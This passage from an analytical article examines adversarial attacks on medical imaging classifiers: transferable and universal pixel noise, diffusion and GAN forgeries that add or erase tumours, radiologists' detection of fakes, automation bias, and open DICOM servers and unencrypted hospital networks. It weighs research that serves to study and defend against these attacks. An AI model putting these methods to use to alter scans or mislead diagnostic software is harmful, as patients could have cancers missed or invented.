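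Someone could therefore fix such a pattern to a camera lens before the camera takes pictures. A hash computed at capture would then match the patched image, so the image would pass as genuine. Finlayson and colleagues point out this gap in their own proposed defence. But anyone who opened the image would see the patch, so it would be a poor choice when a clinician also looks at the image.

As a control, they pasted on pieces of ordinary images that the model had classified most confidently as the target class. These reduced accuracy much less than the crafted patches did, so the crafted patches don't work only by covering part of the picture. For collapsed lungs, the control left accuracy at 92.1% but reduced the AUC to 0.539, barely better than guessing. This suggests that most of the test X-rays were healthy and that the classifier was calling nearly every X-ray healthy. An ordinary patch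 also reduced the AUC for melanoma to chance.

### Cancer scans and a change of one grey level

Later experiments on cancer imaging used much smaller perturbations. A review by Borra and colleagues reports that noise with ε = 0.004 reduced accuracy to 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI. The figures appear to come from Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2022), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, who attacked a separate cancer classifier for each kind of scan. The CT classifier looked for malignant lung nodules.

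The mammography figure is the same as in the group's 2023 study of detectors. If the noise corrected no mistakes, it made about 69% of the classifier's correct answers wrong.

This budget is a fifth of the one in the 2018 experiment. In the linear example it would have lowered the score only from 2.5 to 1.5, and the classifier would still have called the mammogram malignant. The real classifiers must have been more sensitive than the example, or had more images close to the threshold. A mammography classifier with a clean accuracy of 76.4% probably had many borderline cases. A better model might have fewer, but the melanoma, lung and eye classifiers of 2018 were all more accurate on clean images, and their accuracy still fell to zero at the larger budget.

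A budget of 0.004 is about one grey level in an image with 256 levels. Many scanners record 4,096 or more, and with 4,096 levels the same budget allows a change of about 16. A radiologist still wouldn't normally see it, but an attacker who altered the stored file would have more intermediate values to choose from than in a 256-level image.

### Why noise carries over from one model to another

A hospital's vendor won't normally publish its model's parameters, so an outsider would have to compute the noise on a substitute. The linear example shows when this should work. Suppose the substitute's weights have the same sign as the real model's at a share q of the pixels, and all weights are the same size. The noise then lowers the real score at those pixels and raises it at the rest, for a total shift of

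5.0 × (2q − 1)

If the signs agree at half the pixels, the shift is about zero, as it would be with random noise. If they agree at 60%, the shift is 1.0. At 75% it is 2.5, just enough to bring the mammogram in the example to the threshold. The two models can therefore disagree at up to a quarter of the pixels before the attack on that image fails, and images with scores nearer the threshold need less agreement.

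Models built in similar ways are more likely to agree. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) identified two influences on transfer that earlier work on medical images had not explored: whether the models had been pre-trained on ImageNet, and how much their development data differed. By the arithmetic above, shared pre-training should raise q and different development data should lower it.

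When Finlayson and colleagues wrote, nearly all of the most successful published methods in medical imaging were adaptations of the same few ImageNet models. The researchers expected developers to keep publishing their architectures for transparency, which would help an attacker choose a substitute model.

Their own black-box test favoured the attacker, because the substitute had the same architecture and pre-training as the target. Hasan and colleagues got a different result on malaria. Noise from a substitute overturned only about 17% of their compressed network's correct answers, leaving it with 81.00% accuracy, whereas white-box PGD had overturned all of them. Keeping a model's parameters secret may therefore give real protection, but the amount varies too much between experiments for a developer to rely on secrecy without testing the particular model.

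### Are medical images easier to attack?

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) found that medical models can be more vulnerable to adversarial attacks than models for natural images. But it also found that simple detectors could tell attacked medical images from clean ones with an AUC above 0.98.

Hasan and colleagues cite work attributing the vulnerability to the standardised appearance of medical images and the similarity between the diseased area and its background. A photographed dog differs from the lawn in many obvious ways, but a tumour can differ from the surrounding tissue by only a slight change of texture, so a small change to the image can outweigh the evidence for a diagnosis.

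Standardisation also makes attacks easier. Noise meant for a self-driving car's camera has to work at different distances, angles and light levels. A radiographer positions the patient and sets the exposure according to a protocol, so, as Finlayson and colleagues note, an attack on a medical image has to work under less varied conditions.

These explanations are plausible, but comparisons between medical and natural images are hard to interpret. A medical classifier with two classes and a few thousand training images differs from an ImageNet classifier in many ways besides subject matter. A smaller or less varied training set could make it fragile, as could the larger number of borderline cases.

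In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to make the noise less conspicuous. They think it is detectable partly because it changes areas outside the lesion, so their attack confines it to the lesion. One network outlines the lesion, and another finds the features that the classifier relies on most. A further constraint preserves the image's texture. The team expected the noise to transfer well to other classifiers because different classifiers tend to rely on similar features in the lesion.

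They tested it on four convolutional networks with two public collections, one of more than 10,000 skin images and one of 3,662 retinal photographs. The attack succeeded 90.30% of the time on average on retinal images sorted into five grades of disease, and 37.44% on skin images sorted only into benign and malignant. The skin-image average was still 1.45 to 22.29 percentage points higher than those of rival methods.

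Li and colleagues explain the low figure by the merging of seven skin diagnoses into two groups. A change from one benign diagnosis to another no longer counts as an error, so the attack has to move an image further to cross a boundary. However, a similar merger barely reduced the success of the retinal attack, which still reached 89.00% with two classes. They also note that skin lesions are smaller and more varied than the signs of retinal disease. This probably matters more, because an attack confined to a small lesion has fewer pixels to change.

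The skin result is the relevant one for a cancer programme, and it is much less alarming than the 90% figure. However, it is unclear how much the attacks behind both results could change each pixel, because the paper gives the maximum as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. The smaller value is two or three grey levels out of 256, but the larger is about 25, which people might well notice.

### Pairs of mammograms and images with many colours

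Radiologists often compare a mammogram with the previous one, and some newer models do the same. In *Longitudinal Mammogram Exam-Based Breast Cancer Diagnosis Models*, Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extra evidence makes these models harder to fool, using data from 590 breast cancer patients who each had two successive examinations.

Their attack exploits the relationship the model has learned between the features of the two examinations. The attack was black-box, because they computed the noise on a substitute model and then transferred it to the target models. It reversed the target models' diagnoses more often than several established methods did, even when the models had been trained with existing defences. Using an earlier examination therefore does not guarantee safety, at least when the model itself makes the comparison.

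Hyperspectral imaging gives an attacker even more numbers to alter. An ordinary colour photograph records three values at each point, while a hyperspectral image records light in many narrow wavelength bands, which can reveal chemical differences between tissues. By the square-root rule in the linear example, the advantage of crafted noise over random noise would be nearly eight times as large in a 60-band image as in a single-band image of the same size.

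*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Hyperspectral Imaging Exploiting Spectral Spatial Dependencies* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on classifiers for images of the brain and the bile duct. These classifiers judge tissue partly from neighbouring points and from patterns at several scales. Earlier attacks came mostly from satellite imaging, where scale matters less, and treated each point more or less separately. Gu and colleagues instead coordinated the changes across neighbouring points and scales. They report that small changes made this way were more effective than earlier methods at making classifiers misjudge tumour regions. This is the error that matters most if a surgeon uses the image to decide where a tumour ends.

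### Transformers and tissue slides

Researchers have disagreed most in pathology about whether the choice of network can protect against attacks. A vision transformer cuts an image into small tiles and uses information from all of them to represent each one, whereas a convolutional network builds up from local patterns. In 2022, *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* compared the two on tissue slides. Both types of network did equally well on clean images, but the transformers were "orders of magnitude more robust" to both white-box and black-box attacks. The paper recommended transformers for large-scale deployment because of this inherent protection.

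More recent results make that advice look doubtful. The malaria network that fell to zero under PGD was a transformer. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) poses a larger challenge. All seven foundation models in its main experiment were transformers. A foundation model learns from a very large collection of images, often millions of slides, to turn a picture into a list of features. Developers can then add a small classifier for a particular task.

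Wang and colleagues looked for a single noise pattern that would change the features of any image as much as possible. Computing it for one model, UNI2-h, took about 13 minutes with 900 training images.

They then added the pattern to images of colorectal tissue that they had not used to create the pattern or train the classifier. The classifier sorted these images into nine types, including tumour and normal tissue. With UNI2-h, its accuracy fell from 97.37% to 12.27%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine equally common types. The same pattern reduced accuracy from 97.23% to 25.52% with Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% with Prov-GigaPath. Random noise of the same maximum size had almost no effect on any of the models, much as the linear example predicts.

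The pattern also worked on convolutional networks. On another set of images, KimiaNet fell from 92.75% to 46.89% and CSCO from 83.14% to 20.01%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models all rely on cell nuclei, which are central to diagnosis. The optimised pattern contains dark spots that resemble scattered nuclei, and these may disrupt any model that has learned to detect nuclei.

Differences in attack strength may explain much of the conflict with the 2022 result. When Wang and colleagues used the weaker, single-step FGSM instead, UNI2-h kept 67.2% accuracy and Virchow2 70.5%, so that test alone would have made the same transformers look fairly robust. The tasks also differed, with the earlier work classifying whole slides and the later work mostly small patches.

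The size of the noise may matter as well. Wang and colleagues set ε to 20, presumably on a scale from 0 to 255, which would be about 0.08, or roughly four times the limit in the 2018 experiment and 20 times the limit for CT, mammography and MRI. They describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but also mention "clear visual perturbations" on a set of tumour images from another source. A pathologist might notice the pattern on some slides.

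### One patient's slide or everyone's

The same paper compares noise made for a single image, for one type of tissue, and for any image. The classifier, again using UNI2-h, was 97.37% accurate before the attacks.

| Noise computed for | Accuracy on the images used to compute it | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Each image separately | 0.00% | 95.00% |
| One type of tissue | 1.42% | 29.80% |
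| Any image | 14.10% | 12.27% |

Noise made for one image always worked on that image but had almost no effect on others. To target a patient with such noise, an attacker needs a digital copy of the patient's image before the classifier processes it, and enough time to compute the noise. An intruder could instead prepare the universal pattern in advance, without the patient's image, and add it to any incoming slides, including that patient's.

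The universal pattern is better suited to sabotaging a laboratory than to hiding one person's cancer, because the intruder would not control which wrong answer the classifier gave. Wang and colleagues found that the pattern spread the classifier's probability across the wrong answers without favouring any particular one, so it would be an unreliable way to have a tumour classified as normal. It would also cause many obvious errors in other results, such as fat classified as muscle, which staff might notice quickly.

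A diagnosis usually depends on a whole slide, and combining thousands of patches could in principle dilute the effect of an attack. Wang and colleagues tested this on SlideChat, a vision-language model that answers written questions about a slide. They computed a new pattern with the image encoder that SlideChat uses, so the attacker had inside knowledge of the model. Accuracy across all the diagnostic questions fell from 54.2% to 49.1%. For oestrogen receptor status, which helps determine the treatment of breast cancer, it fell from 79.3% to 60.6%, and for progesterone receptor status from 70.4% to 61.2%.

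The team concludes that the damage accumulates as the model combines the patches. The overall drop of five percentage points is weak evidence for this, since it is far smaller than most of the drops on single patches. The result for oestrogen receptors is more worrying, but SlideChat was unreliable even before the attack. An accuracy of 54.2% also has less room to fall than one of 97%.

### Changes made by an image generator

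An attacker can also use a generative model to redraw the image. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model, which creates pictures by removing noise, guided by a written prompt. They gave it an existing X-ray and a short prompt containing an invented word. The attack adjusted the word's meaning within the model until the classifier mislabelled the redrawn X-ray. The method favoured images close to the original but set no fixed limit on the change to each pixel.

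The team tested three networks on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The AUC fell from 0.793 to 0.389 for DenseNet, from 0.756 to 0.565 for ResNet and from 0.678 to 0.403 for EfficientNet. When the networks had to recognise many chest diseases at once, the AUC fell from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49. The redrawn X-rays resembled the originals more closely than X-rays altered by FGSM or PGD did, according to three standard measures of image similarity.

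Pal and colleagues conclude that their attack was the most damaging, but the PGD attack they compared it with was surprisingly weak. It reduced the AUC of the ResNet classifier for atelectasis only from 0.756 to 0.745, even though the noise was visible. In the 2018 experiment, white-box PGD brought the AUC of a ResNet for collapsed lungs to zero with noise that the team couldn't see. Pal and colleagues' attack probably outperformed PGD more because of the settings for PGD than because of the advantages of diffusion. They also didn't test X-rays that had gone through the generator without an attack, so some of the loss may come from redrawing them.

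Redrawing an image also makes it harder to separate pixel noise from content tampering. In a preliminary check, a clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered atelectasis images but for only 73.8% of those in the multi-disease test. Where the reading changed, the generator may have altered the visible signs of disease, so the classifier's new answer might be correct for the altered image. Counting every changed answer as an error could therefore overstate how often the classifier misread the image it was given.

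### From research models to hospital software

All of these experiments attacked research models, mostly with public images. Wang and colleagues argue from their black-box results that even proprietary systems, potentially including some regulated by the FDA, can be compromised, but they didn't test such a system. A commercial product may differ from the attacker's substitute model in its architecture, training images and method of combining several views of the same breast. Each difference would tend to make transfer less reliable, but none rules it out.

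The difference could also be smaller for products built on public models. The seven pathology models that Wang and colleagues attacked are available for download. If a vendor adds a small private classifier to one of them, an attacker can still compute noise using the public model, which turns the image into features. This kind of attack distorts those features before they reach the vendor's classifier, so the attacker doesn't need access to that classifier.

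Most of the experiments also assume that the attacker can feed the finished image directly to the network, but hospital software resizes the scan first. If the software halves the width and height by averaging each block of four pixels, noise that brightens two pixels in a block and darkens the other two by the same amount disappears, while noise that brightens all four survives in full. An attack that works in the laboratory may therefore fail in the archive unless the attacker knows how the software resizes scans and plans for it. Transfer tests that give both models images of the same size don't measure this effect.

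Accuracy under attack is also a poor guide to the number of cancers missed, because it counts both false alarms and missed cancers as errors. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 100 test images, 10 of which show cancer. An attack that made it flag only the 90 healthy images incorrectly would reduce accuracy to 10% without causing any missed cancers. For a screening programme, the useful figure is the share of correctly flagged cancers that an attack changes to "benign". Researchers could easily report this, but headline results usually give overall accuracy or AUC.

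Most of the designs also leave out the clinician. Finlayson and colleagues judged for themselves that their pixel noise was invisible, and Wang and colleagues relied mainly on comparing images side by side. Neither method measures how often a radiologist or pathologist, working at normal speed with the classifier's wrong answer on the screen, would still find the cancer.

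## Whether clinicians notice tampered images and wrong AI advice

Experiments with both content tampering and pixel noise suggest that radiologists catch some errors, but far fewer than people commonly assume when they respond to the laboratory results, especially when the radiologists have no reason to be suspicious. Catching the error is a different task for each attack. The radiologist has to notice that a tampered image is false, whereas with pixel noise she has to trust her own reading over the software's.

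### When nobody has mentioned tampering

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) came closest to testing what would happen in a hospital that did not know about an attack. The study used generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to make convincing forgeries by training against a second that tries to tell them from real images. One pair of networks learned to add nodules to lung CT scans and another learned to remove them. The software changed only a small block of tissue around each nodule and matched it to its surroundings, so the rest of the scan stayed genuine and at full resolution.

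Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then diagnosed 80 complete scans, spending about ten minutes on each. The team had added cancers to 30 of the scans and removed them from another 30. The remaining 20 were authentic, and half of those showed cancer. The radiologists didn't know that the team had altered any of the scans.

They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added nodules and called 94% of the patients with removed nodules healthy. The paper's detailed table gives a slightly lower figure for removals, 81 of 90 readings, or 90%. Most of the scans had been tampered with, but on the authentic ones they made one mistake in 60 readings, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

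The team also asked the radiologists whether anything had looked abnormal. The only remark in 180 readings of tampered scans came from one radiologist, who mentioned some noise where a cancer used to be. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that the radiologists missed the tampering because of inattentional blindness, in which someone absorbed in one task overlooks something obvious but unrelated. The radiologists were looking for large nodules, not odd texture. They agreed that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy and that all needed some follow-up.

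RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a larger study led by Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. It used 264 X-rays, half of them generated by AI. In the first phase, 17 radiologists from six countries rated the quality of 154 X-rays of various parts of the body, including 77 made by ChatGPT, and diagnosed each one. When the team asked afterwards about anything unusual, 41% of the radiologists volunteered that some of the images came from AI.

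That figure refers to seven of the 17 radiologists, not to the share of fakes they caught, according to the study's abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints in *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. The other ten had looked at 77 generated X-rays without remarking that any were generated. A radiologist whose hospital was hit by a patient-targeted attack might see only one such image.

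### When readers know that some images are false

Mirsky and colleagues then told their radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The radiologists still made the wrong diagnosis in 9 of 15 readings (60%) of scans with added cancers and 13 of 15 (87%) of scans with removed ones. These readings covered only five scans of each kind. The warning probably helped with added cancers, but the small change for removals could easily be chance. The radiologists also mistook some real findings for forgeries and had little confidence in their answers. Mirsky and colleagues think that doctors this unsure might not report a suspicion.

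Cruder forgeries were much easier to spot. The team used a program to paste nodules from other patients' scans into ten healthy scans, then asked one of the radiologists to sort these from ten scans with real cancers. The radiologist identified every forgery but also suspected three of the genuine scans. Severed airways, mismatched noise and badly aligned edges revealed the pasted nodules. Human review therefore offers decent protection against a clumsy attacker, at least when the reader has been alerted to possible tampering.

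Visible faults made a similar difference in mammography. In *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (2018), Becker, Jendele and colleagues trained a network to turn healthy-looking mammograms into cancerous-looking ones and the reverse. Three radiologists rated how likely they would be to recall each woman and said whether they thought each image was original. They knew a computer had modified some images, but not what the study was about.

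In the first test, the radiologists viewed 60 images of 256 by 256 pixels, half of them altered. Their AUCs for telling altered images from originals were 0.66, 0.50 and 0.48, so two of them did no better than chance. In a second test, with 72 images of 512 by 408 pixels, the AUCs rose to between 0.92 and 0.97. The network had left grid-like patterns that were easier to see at the higher resolution. By then the radiologists also knew roughly which faults to expect, so the higher resolution doesn't explain all of the improvement.

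Radiologists who recognise an altered mammogram still need a new one, because they cannot reliably tell from the altered image whether the woman has cancer. Becker and colleagues compared radiologists' recall ratings with each woman's original diagnosis. In the second test, the radiologists' AUC for cancer was between 0.77 and 0.84 on the original images but between 0.59 and 0.69 on the altered ones. In the first test, it fell clearly for only one radiologist, from 0.85 to 0.63.

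These forgeries were also far from perfect, since the AUC was 0.6 and would have been 0 if they had reversed the appearance of every breast. The network mostly weakened the evidence, which is worrying but less dangerous than a convincing false negative.

Image generators have improved since then. Once Tordjman's team had told them the study's purpose, the radiologists distinguished the ChatGPT X-rays from real ones with 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. On another 110 chest X-rays, half of them made by a specialised model called RoentGen, average accuracy was 70%. The number of years of experience made no measurable difference. The fakes tended to look too tidy, with very smooth bones, straight spines and symmetrical lungs.

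AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports a similar success rate for images from another generator. In a test described in *MAM-E*, a radiologist with 30 years of experience did no better than chance at telling synthetic mammograms from real ones (AUC 0.49). The test involved one radiologist and a few dozen images, so it shows little more than that an experienced radiologist can fail at this task.

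A forged scan in a hospital archive has to resemble the patient, so an attacker would have little use for most of these pictures, which depict nobody in particular. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, compared X-rays that two commercial models generated from a written description alone with X-rays that the same models generated by adding disease to a real, healthy X-ray. None of the diseases was cancer. Four radiologists identified 56.1% of the fakes made from text but 34.0% of those built on a real image. They also wrongly suspected 7.6% of the genuine X-rays.

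If half the images were fake, as in Tordjman's study, those rates would give an accuracy of about 74% for fakes made from text and 63% for fakes built on a real X-ray. Tordjman's 75% is almost the same as the first figure, so it probably overstates how well radiologists would detect tampering with a patient's own scan.

### Training readers to spot forgeries

Radiologists may miss forgeries because they have never seen one, in which case showing them examples might help. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested this in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, using 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women. Their networks inserted cancerous tissue into healthy images and removed it from images that showed cancer. Five breast imaging specialists judged whether each of 436 mammograms, about half of them altered, was real.

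They then studied 100 examples without an instructor. Each example showed an original image, its altered version and the difference between the two. Finally, they judged 440 new images.

| Years in breast imaging | Fakes identified, before and after | Real images recognised, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 13 | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 12 | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
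| Less than 1 | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

Zhou and colleagues seem too optimistic in calling the results promising for experienced readers. Only the radiologist with 12 years of experience clearly improved. The one with 13 years identified more fakes but also rejected about as many more real images, so she had become more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. The least experienced reader got worse at finding fakes. A course with a teacher and feedback might work better, and Tordjman's team has published a set of fakes with quizzes for this purpose, but training can't be relied on yet.

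The readers in Zhou's study judged whether the images were authentic but did not diagnose them, so the study can't show how many of the unnoticed forgeries would have led to a wrong report.

### Why a more robust classifier would not help

Zhou and colleagues also ran the altered mammograms through a cancer classifier. Of the 363 images that the classifier had originally labeled correctly, the alterations reversed the label on 251 (69.1%). The classifier labeled 42 of the 44 images from which the network had removed a cancer as healthy (95.5%), and 209 of the 319 into which the network had inserted one as cancerous (65.5%). The overall figure mainly reflects insertions because most of the test images were healthy, so the 95.5% is the more relevant figure for missed cancers.

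CT-GAN did similarly well against a classifier that had won a $1 million lung cancer competition. The paper reports that the classifier misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been tampered with, although its detailed table shows that the classifier found cancer in 4 of the 30 scans from which cancer had been removed.

Zhou and colleagues also relabelled each altered mammogram according to what it now appeared to show, so a breast whose cancer the network had erased counted as healthy. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 against those labels, compared with 0.82 on the real mammograms with their true labels. It was therefore better at recognising what the forgeries were meant to show than at diagnosing real women. Zhou and colleagues say that the images fooled the classifier, and it did get the women's health wrong, but mostly because it correctly read what the altered pictures showed.

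Robustness to pixel noise covers only changes within the budget, ε, and erasing a mass normally changes some pixels by far more. Raising ε to cover such changes would require the classifier to give the same answer for the same breast with or without the mass, so it could no longer detect the mass.

A program could instead look for traces of forgery, but that is a different task from looking for cancer. Mirsky's and Tordjman's teams both recommend cryptographic signatures. Like a hash taken when the image is captured, a signature reveals later changes to the file.

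In Zhou's experiment, the network that evaluated the forgeries during training had almost the same design as the classifier under attack. Some of the changes may therefore have exploited quirks of that design, as pixel noise does, without looking like cancer to a radiologist. A more robust classifier might resist those changes. Asking radiologists to diagnose the same images would show how much of the attack relied on them.

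### When the image is true and the advice is wrong

Pixel noise should be much easier for a radiologist to deal with. Zhou and colleagues argue that an expert can readily catch this kind of attack because the software's answer doesn't match what the image plainly shows. Their argument assumes that seeing the software's answer first doesn't change what the expert sees in the image.

Research on automation bias gives reasons to doubt that clinicians will notice wrong AI advice. Automation bias is the tendency to favour the suggestions of automated systems, even over evidence in front of you. It can make a clinician accept a false alarm, or stop looking because the computer has found nothing. In a mammography study covered by Imaging Technology News (2023), radiologists at every level of expertise performed worse when the AI gave wrong advice.

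In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the software fails to mark a cancer. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years of experience, read 60 mammography cases while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with commercial software from Lunit, which marked any region it scored 10 or more out of 100. The team had deliberately included many of the software's errors: 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy cases it had marked.

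For the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) without the software to 39% (five or six) with it. The full paper appeared in *Radiology* in July. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers urge vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms on their own.

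The results for false alarms fit that advice, but they are odd if the readers were simply following the software. In the 14 healthy cases that the software had marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram with three marks scored at 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without the software, but only two did so with it. Readers may have taken a low score as reassurance despite the mark. They may also have become less willing to recall anyone when they had the software to rely on. Either effect would lower sensitivity for the cancers that the software missed.

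The eye-tracking data suggest that readers searched less thoroughly with the software. In the cases with missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations per second with it and 0.47 without it. Taib told Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, that readers searched less and paused less often when the software failed to highlight the right area. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane goes further, saying that the eye-tracking explains the mechanism. But the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while the number of cancers found fell by almost half, so some readers probably looked straight at the cancer and dismissed it.

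A radiologist would be in much the same position as these readers if a pixel-noise attack suppressed a mark. In the earlier worked example, a second reader caught half of the faint cancers and 80% of the masses hidden by noise, so the break-even figure was about 62 attacks a year. If seeing the software's output reduced both rates in the same proportion as in Taib's study, the reader would catch 27% of the faint cancers and 44% of the hidden masses, and the break-even figure would fall to about 32.

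That may exaggerate the effect of an attack. The software had missed the study's cancers without any attack, and many were presumably subtle. An attacker can hide a large, obvious mass from the software, but a radiologist might notice it despite the software's output. If she still caught 70% of such masses, the break-even figure would be about 60, hardly different from before. None of these studies tested radiologists with pixel noise, so the size of the effect remains a guess.

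The study has other weaknesses. All the readers used the software in the second round, so anything else that changed between rounds could have affected the results. Hall notes that the readers had little experience of reading with AI and that the study used only one vendor's product. The software was also wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, which should have made an attentive reader wary of it. In a clinic where it was nearly always right, readers might trust it more, and that trust would make an attack on one patient more likely to succeed.

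AI can still improve how radiologists read images. In another eye-tracking study, reported by RSNA (2025), AI support made radiologists more accurate and helped them devote more attention to suspicious areas. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, mentions research published a week after Taib's, in which AI brought the cancer detection rate of general radiologists closer to that of breast specialists. Relying on software that is usually right helps radiologists, but it also makes them less accurate when the software is wrong about a particular patient.

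Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the software's output. This takes little effort and should restore much of the radiologist's independence when an attack uses pixel noise or a falsified score, but it doesn't help against content tampering.

### How the clinic differs from the experiments

Fake images were far more common in the experiments than they would be in any hospital. They made up about half of the images in Becker's, Zhou's and Tordjman's tests, three-quarters in the main CT-GAN trial and four-fifths in Wang's. Readers who know that fakes are common have good reason to look for them, and they get plenty of practice at spotting them.

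The most successful reader in Zhou's study identified 71% of the fakes and wrongly suspected 6% of the real images. If she checked a million examinations at those rates, and 25 had been tampered with (the break-even rate in the simplest version of the worked example), she would catch about 18 fakes and raise about 60,000 false alarms, more than 3,000 for each fake caught. No department could investigate that many. She would soon learn to ignore her suspicions, and would then miss more of the fakes.

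Her false-alarm rate might also be higher in a clinic. Before the mixed test, Zhou and colleagues gave the readers 100 mammograms without telling them that all were real. This reader called 40% of them fake. She seems to have recognised real images more easily once she had fakes to compare them with, which she wouldn't have in a clinic.

People also overlook more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers are more likely to miss a cancer when fewer of the cases they read have one. He put the prevalence in North American screening at about 0.4%, or one in 250. At one forgery per 40,000 examinations, tampering would be 160 times rarer than that, and most radiologists wouldn't be looking for it.

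The small number of readers is another problem. Becker and CT-GAN each used three, Wang four and Zhou five. Mirsky and colleagues argue that more radiologists would probably not have changed their results, because the three agreed closely with one another. But they agreed on diagnoses, and readers' ability to recognise forgeries varies widely. Zhou's five readers scored from 29% to 71% and Tordjman's 17 from 58% to 92%, so a hospital can't assume that the person on duty is one of the better ones.

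Most of the mammograms were also much smaller than those in clinical use. Becker and colleagues said clinical images had about a hundred times the resolution of their own, and Zhou's larger images had less than a fifth as many pixels as the largest originals. Forgeries were easier to spot in larger images in Becker's second test, but Zhou's results don't support a general rule. Two of Zhou's five readers also judged smaller versions, and one found more of the fakes at the smaller size (61% against 29%) while the other found fewer (31% against 51%). CT-GAN worked on full-resolution scans, so this limitation doesn't weaken its results.

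The readers in these studies usually had only the image, while a radiologist in a clinic may also have the patient's history, earlier scans and several views from the same examination. Routine mammography takes two views of each breast, and an attacker who removed a mass from one view would have to remove it convincingly from the other. Becker's and Zhou's readers judged single images, so their studies may underestimate the chance that someone would notice a mismatch.

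Earlier scans are of limited help in spotting tampering. If a cancer has appeared since the last screening round, removing it makes the new mammogram match the old one. A false cancer added to a healthy breast looks like an ordinary new tumour. An old scan is most useful when it shows a mass or nodule that is missing from the new one, or when the patient can feel a lump that the image doesn't show. In Wang's study, radiologists did better when they could compare a forgery they had missed side by side with a genuine X-ray of the same disease in a different person. However, a radiologist in a clinic would have no reason to ask for that second X-ray.

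## Access to scans through hospital networks and imaging devices

In those reader studies, the researchers altered the images before giving them to the readers. A real attacker has to reach the scan inside a hospital before it is read, and the time available depends on whether the target is the classifier or the radiologist. A PACS usually forwards a new mammogram to the classifier soon after it arrives, while the radiologist may not open it for days. An attacker who breaks into the archive that evening can still mislead the radiologist but is too late to fool the classifier, unless the hospital reruns the classifier. To fool the classifier, an attacker generally must already have access to the scanner, the network or the archive before the patient arrives.

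### One hospital, tested with permission

Mirsky and colleagues, who made the forged lung scans, also tested the radiology department of a working hospital with its permission. They entered the department and connected a device between a CT scanner and the rest of the network. Then they scanned a medical dummy and watched what the scanner sent.

The scanner sent the scan twice, once to an internal web viewer without encryption and once to the PACS over TLS, the protocol that normally encrypts web traffic. The image data in the second copy was readable anyway. Within ten minutes, the team had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 doctors and other staff, which hospital systems were sending across the network unprotected. The passwords may be the more serious finding, because someone who can log in as a doctor doesn't need to intercept anything, and encrypting the link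 from the scanner wouldn't keep them out.

Mirsky and colleagues say that they intercepted and manipulated scans. Their account of the test describes the interception in detail but doesn't report an altered scan reaching the archive or a radiologist's screen, so it shows only that they were in a position to alter scans. This is slightly less certain for the copy sent to the PACS, because TLS 1.2 has some rarely used settings that leave data readable but still detect changes. If the hospital was using one of them, tampering with that copy would have caused an error. The copy sent to the web viewer was neither encrypted nor protected against undetected changes.

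The hospital was probably typical. The team asked around and learned that hospitals don't commonly encrypt traffic inside their imaging networks. Old scanners and databases often can't handle encryption, and some staff wrongly assume that a system with no direct internet connection doesn't need it.

The test shows that access is possible in practice, but it was a single test at one hospital that had agreed to take part, and it is now at least seven years old. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with any success rate above about 5%, so the test can't supply a value for the "chance of access" in the earlier formula.

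### Servers open to the internet

An attacker doesn't have to enter the hospital if the image server accepts connections from anywhere. In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. They called it a quick search, and other researchers have since counted more carefully.

Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, describe the most recent scan of the whole internet for DICOM servers, from January 2026. They tried five network ports that DICOM software commonly uses and asked each server to open a connection and answer a test message, but never requested a patient's record. The scan found 6,646 addresses that seemed to be running DICOM. The team discarded 2,625 of them (39%) as faulty responses or probable honeypots, which are decoys that imitate a vulnerable server to record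 who connects. Of the 4,021 that remained, 42 refused the connection and 3,979 accepted it without encryption or a password.

Three other counts offer a comparison. AuntMinnie's *Unprotected DICOM servers remain a security risk* covers scans of all four billion internet addresses in 2014 and 2016. For *Millions of Patient Records at Risk*, Yazdanmehr (2023) scanned repeatedly for more than six months. For the security company Trend Micro's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, Huq and Alves analysed data from Shodan.

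| Date | Source | Method | Removal of decoys | Servers |
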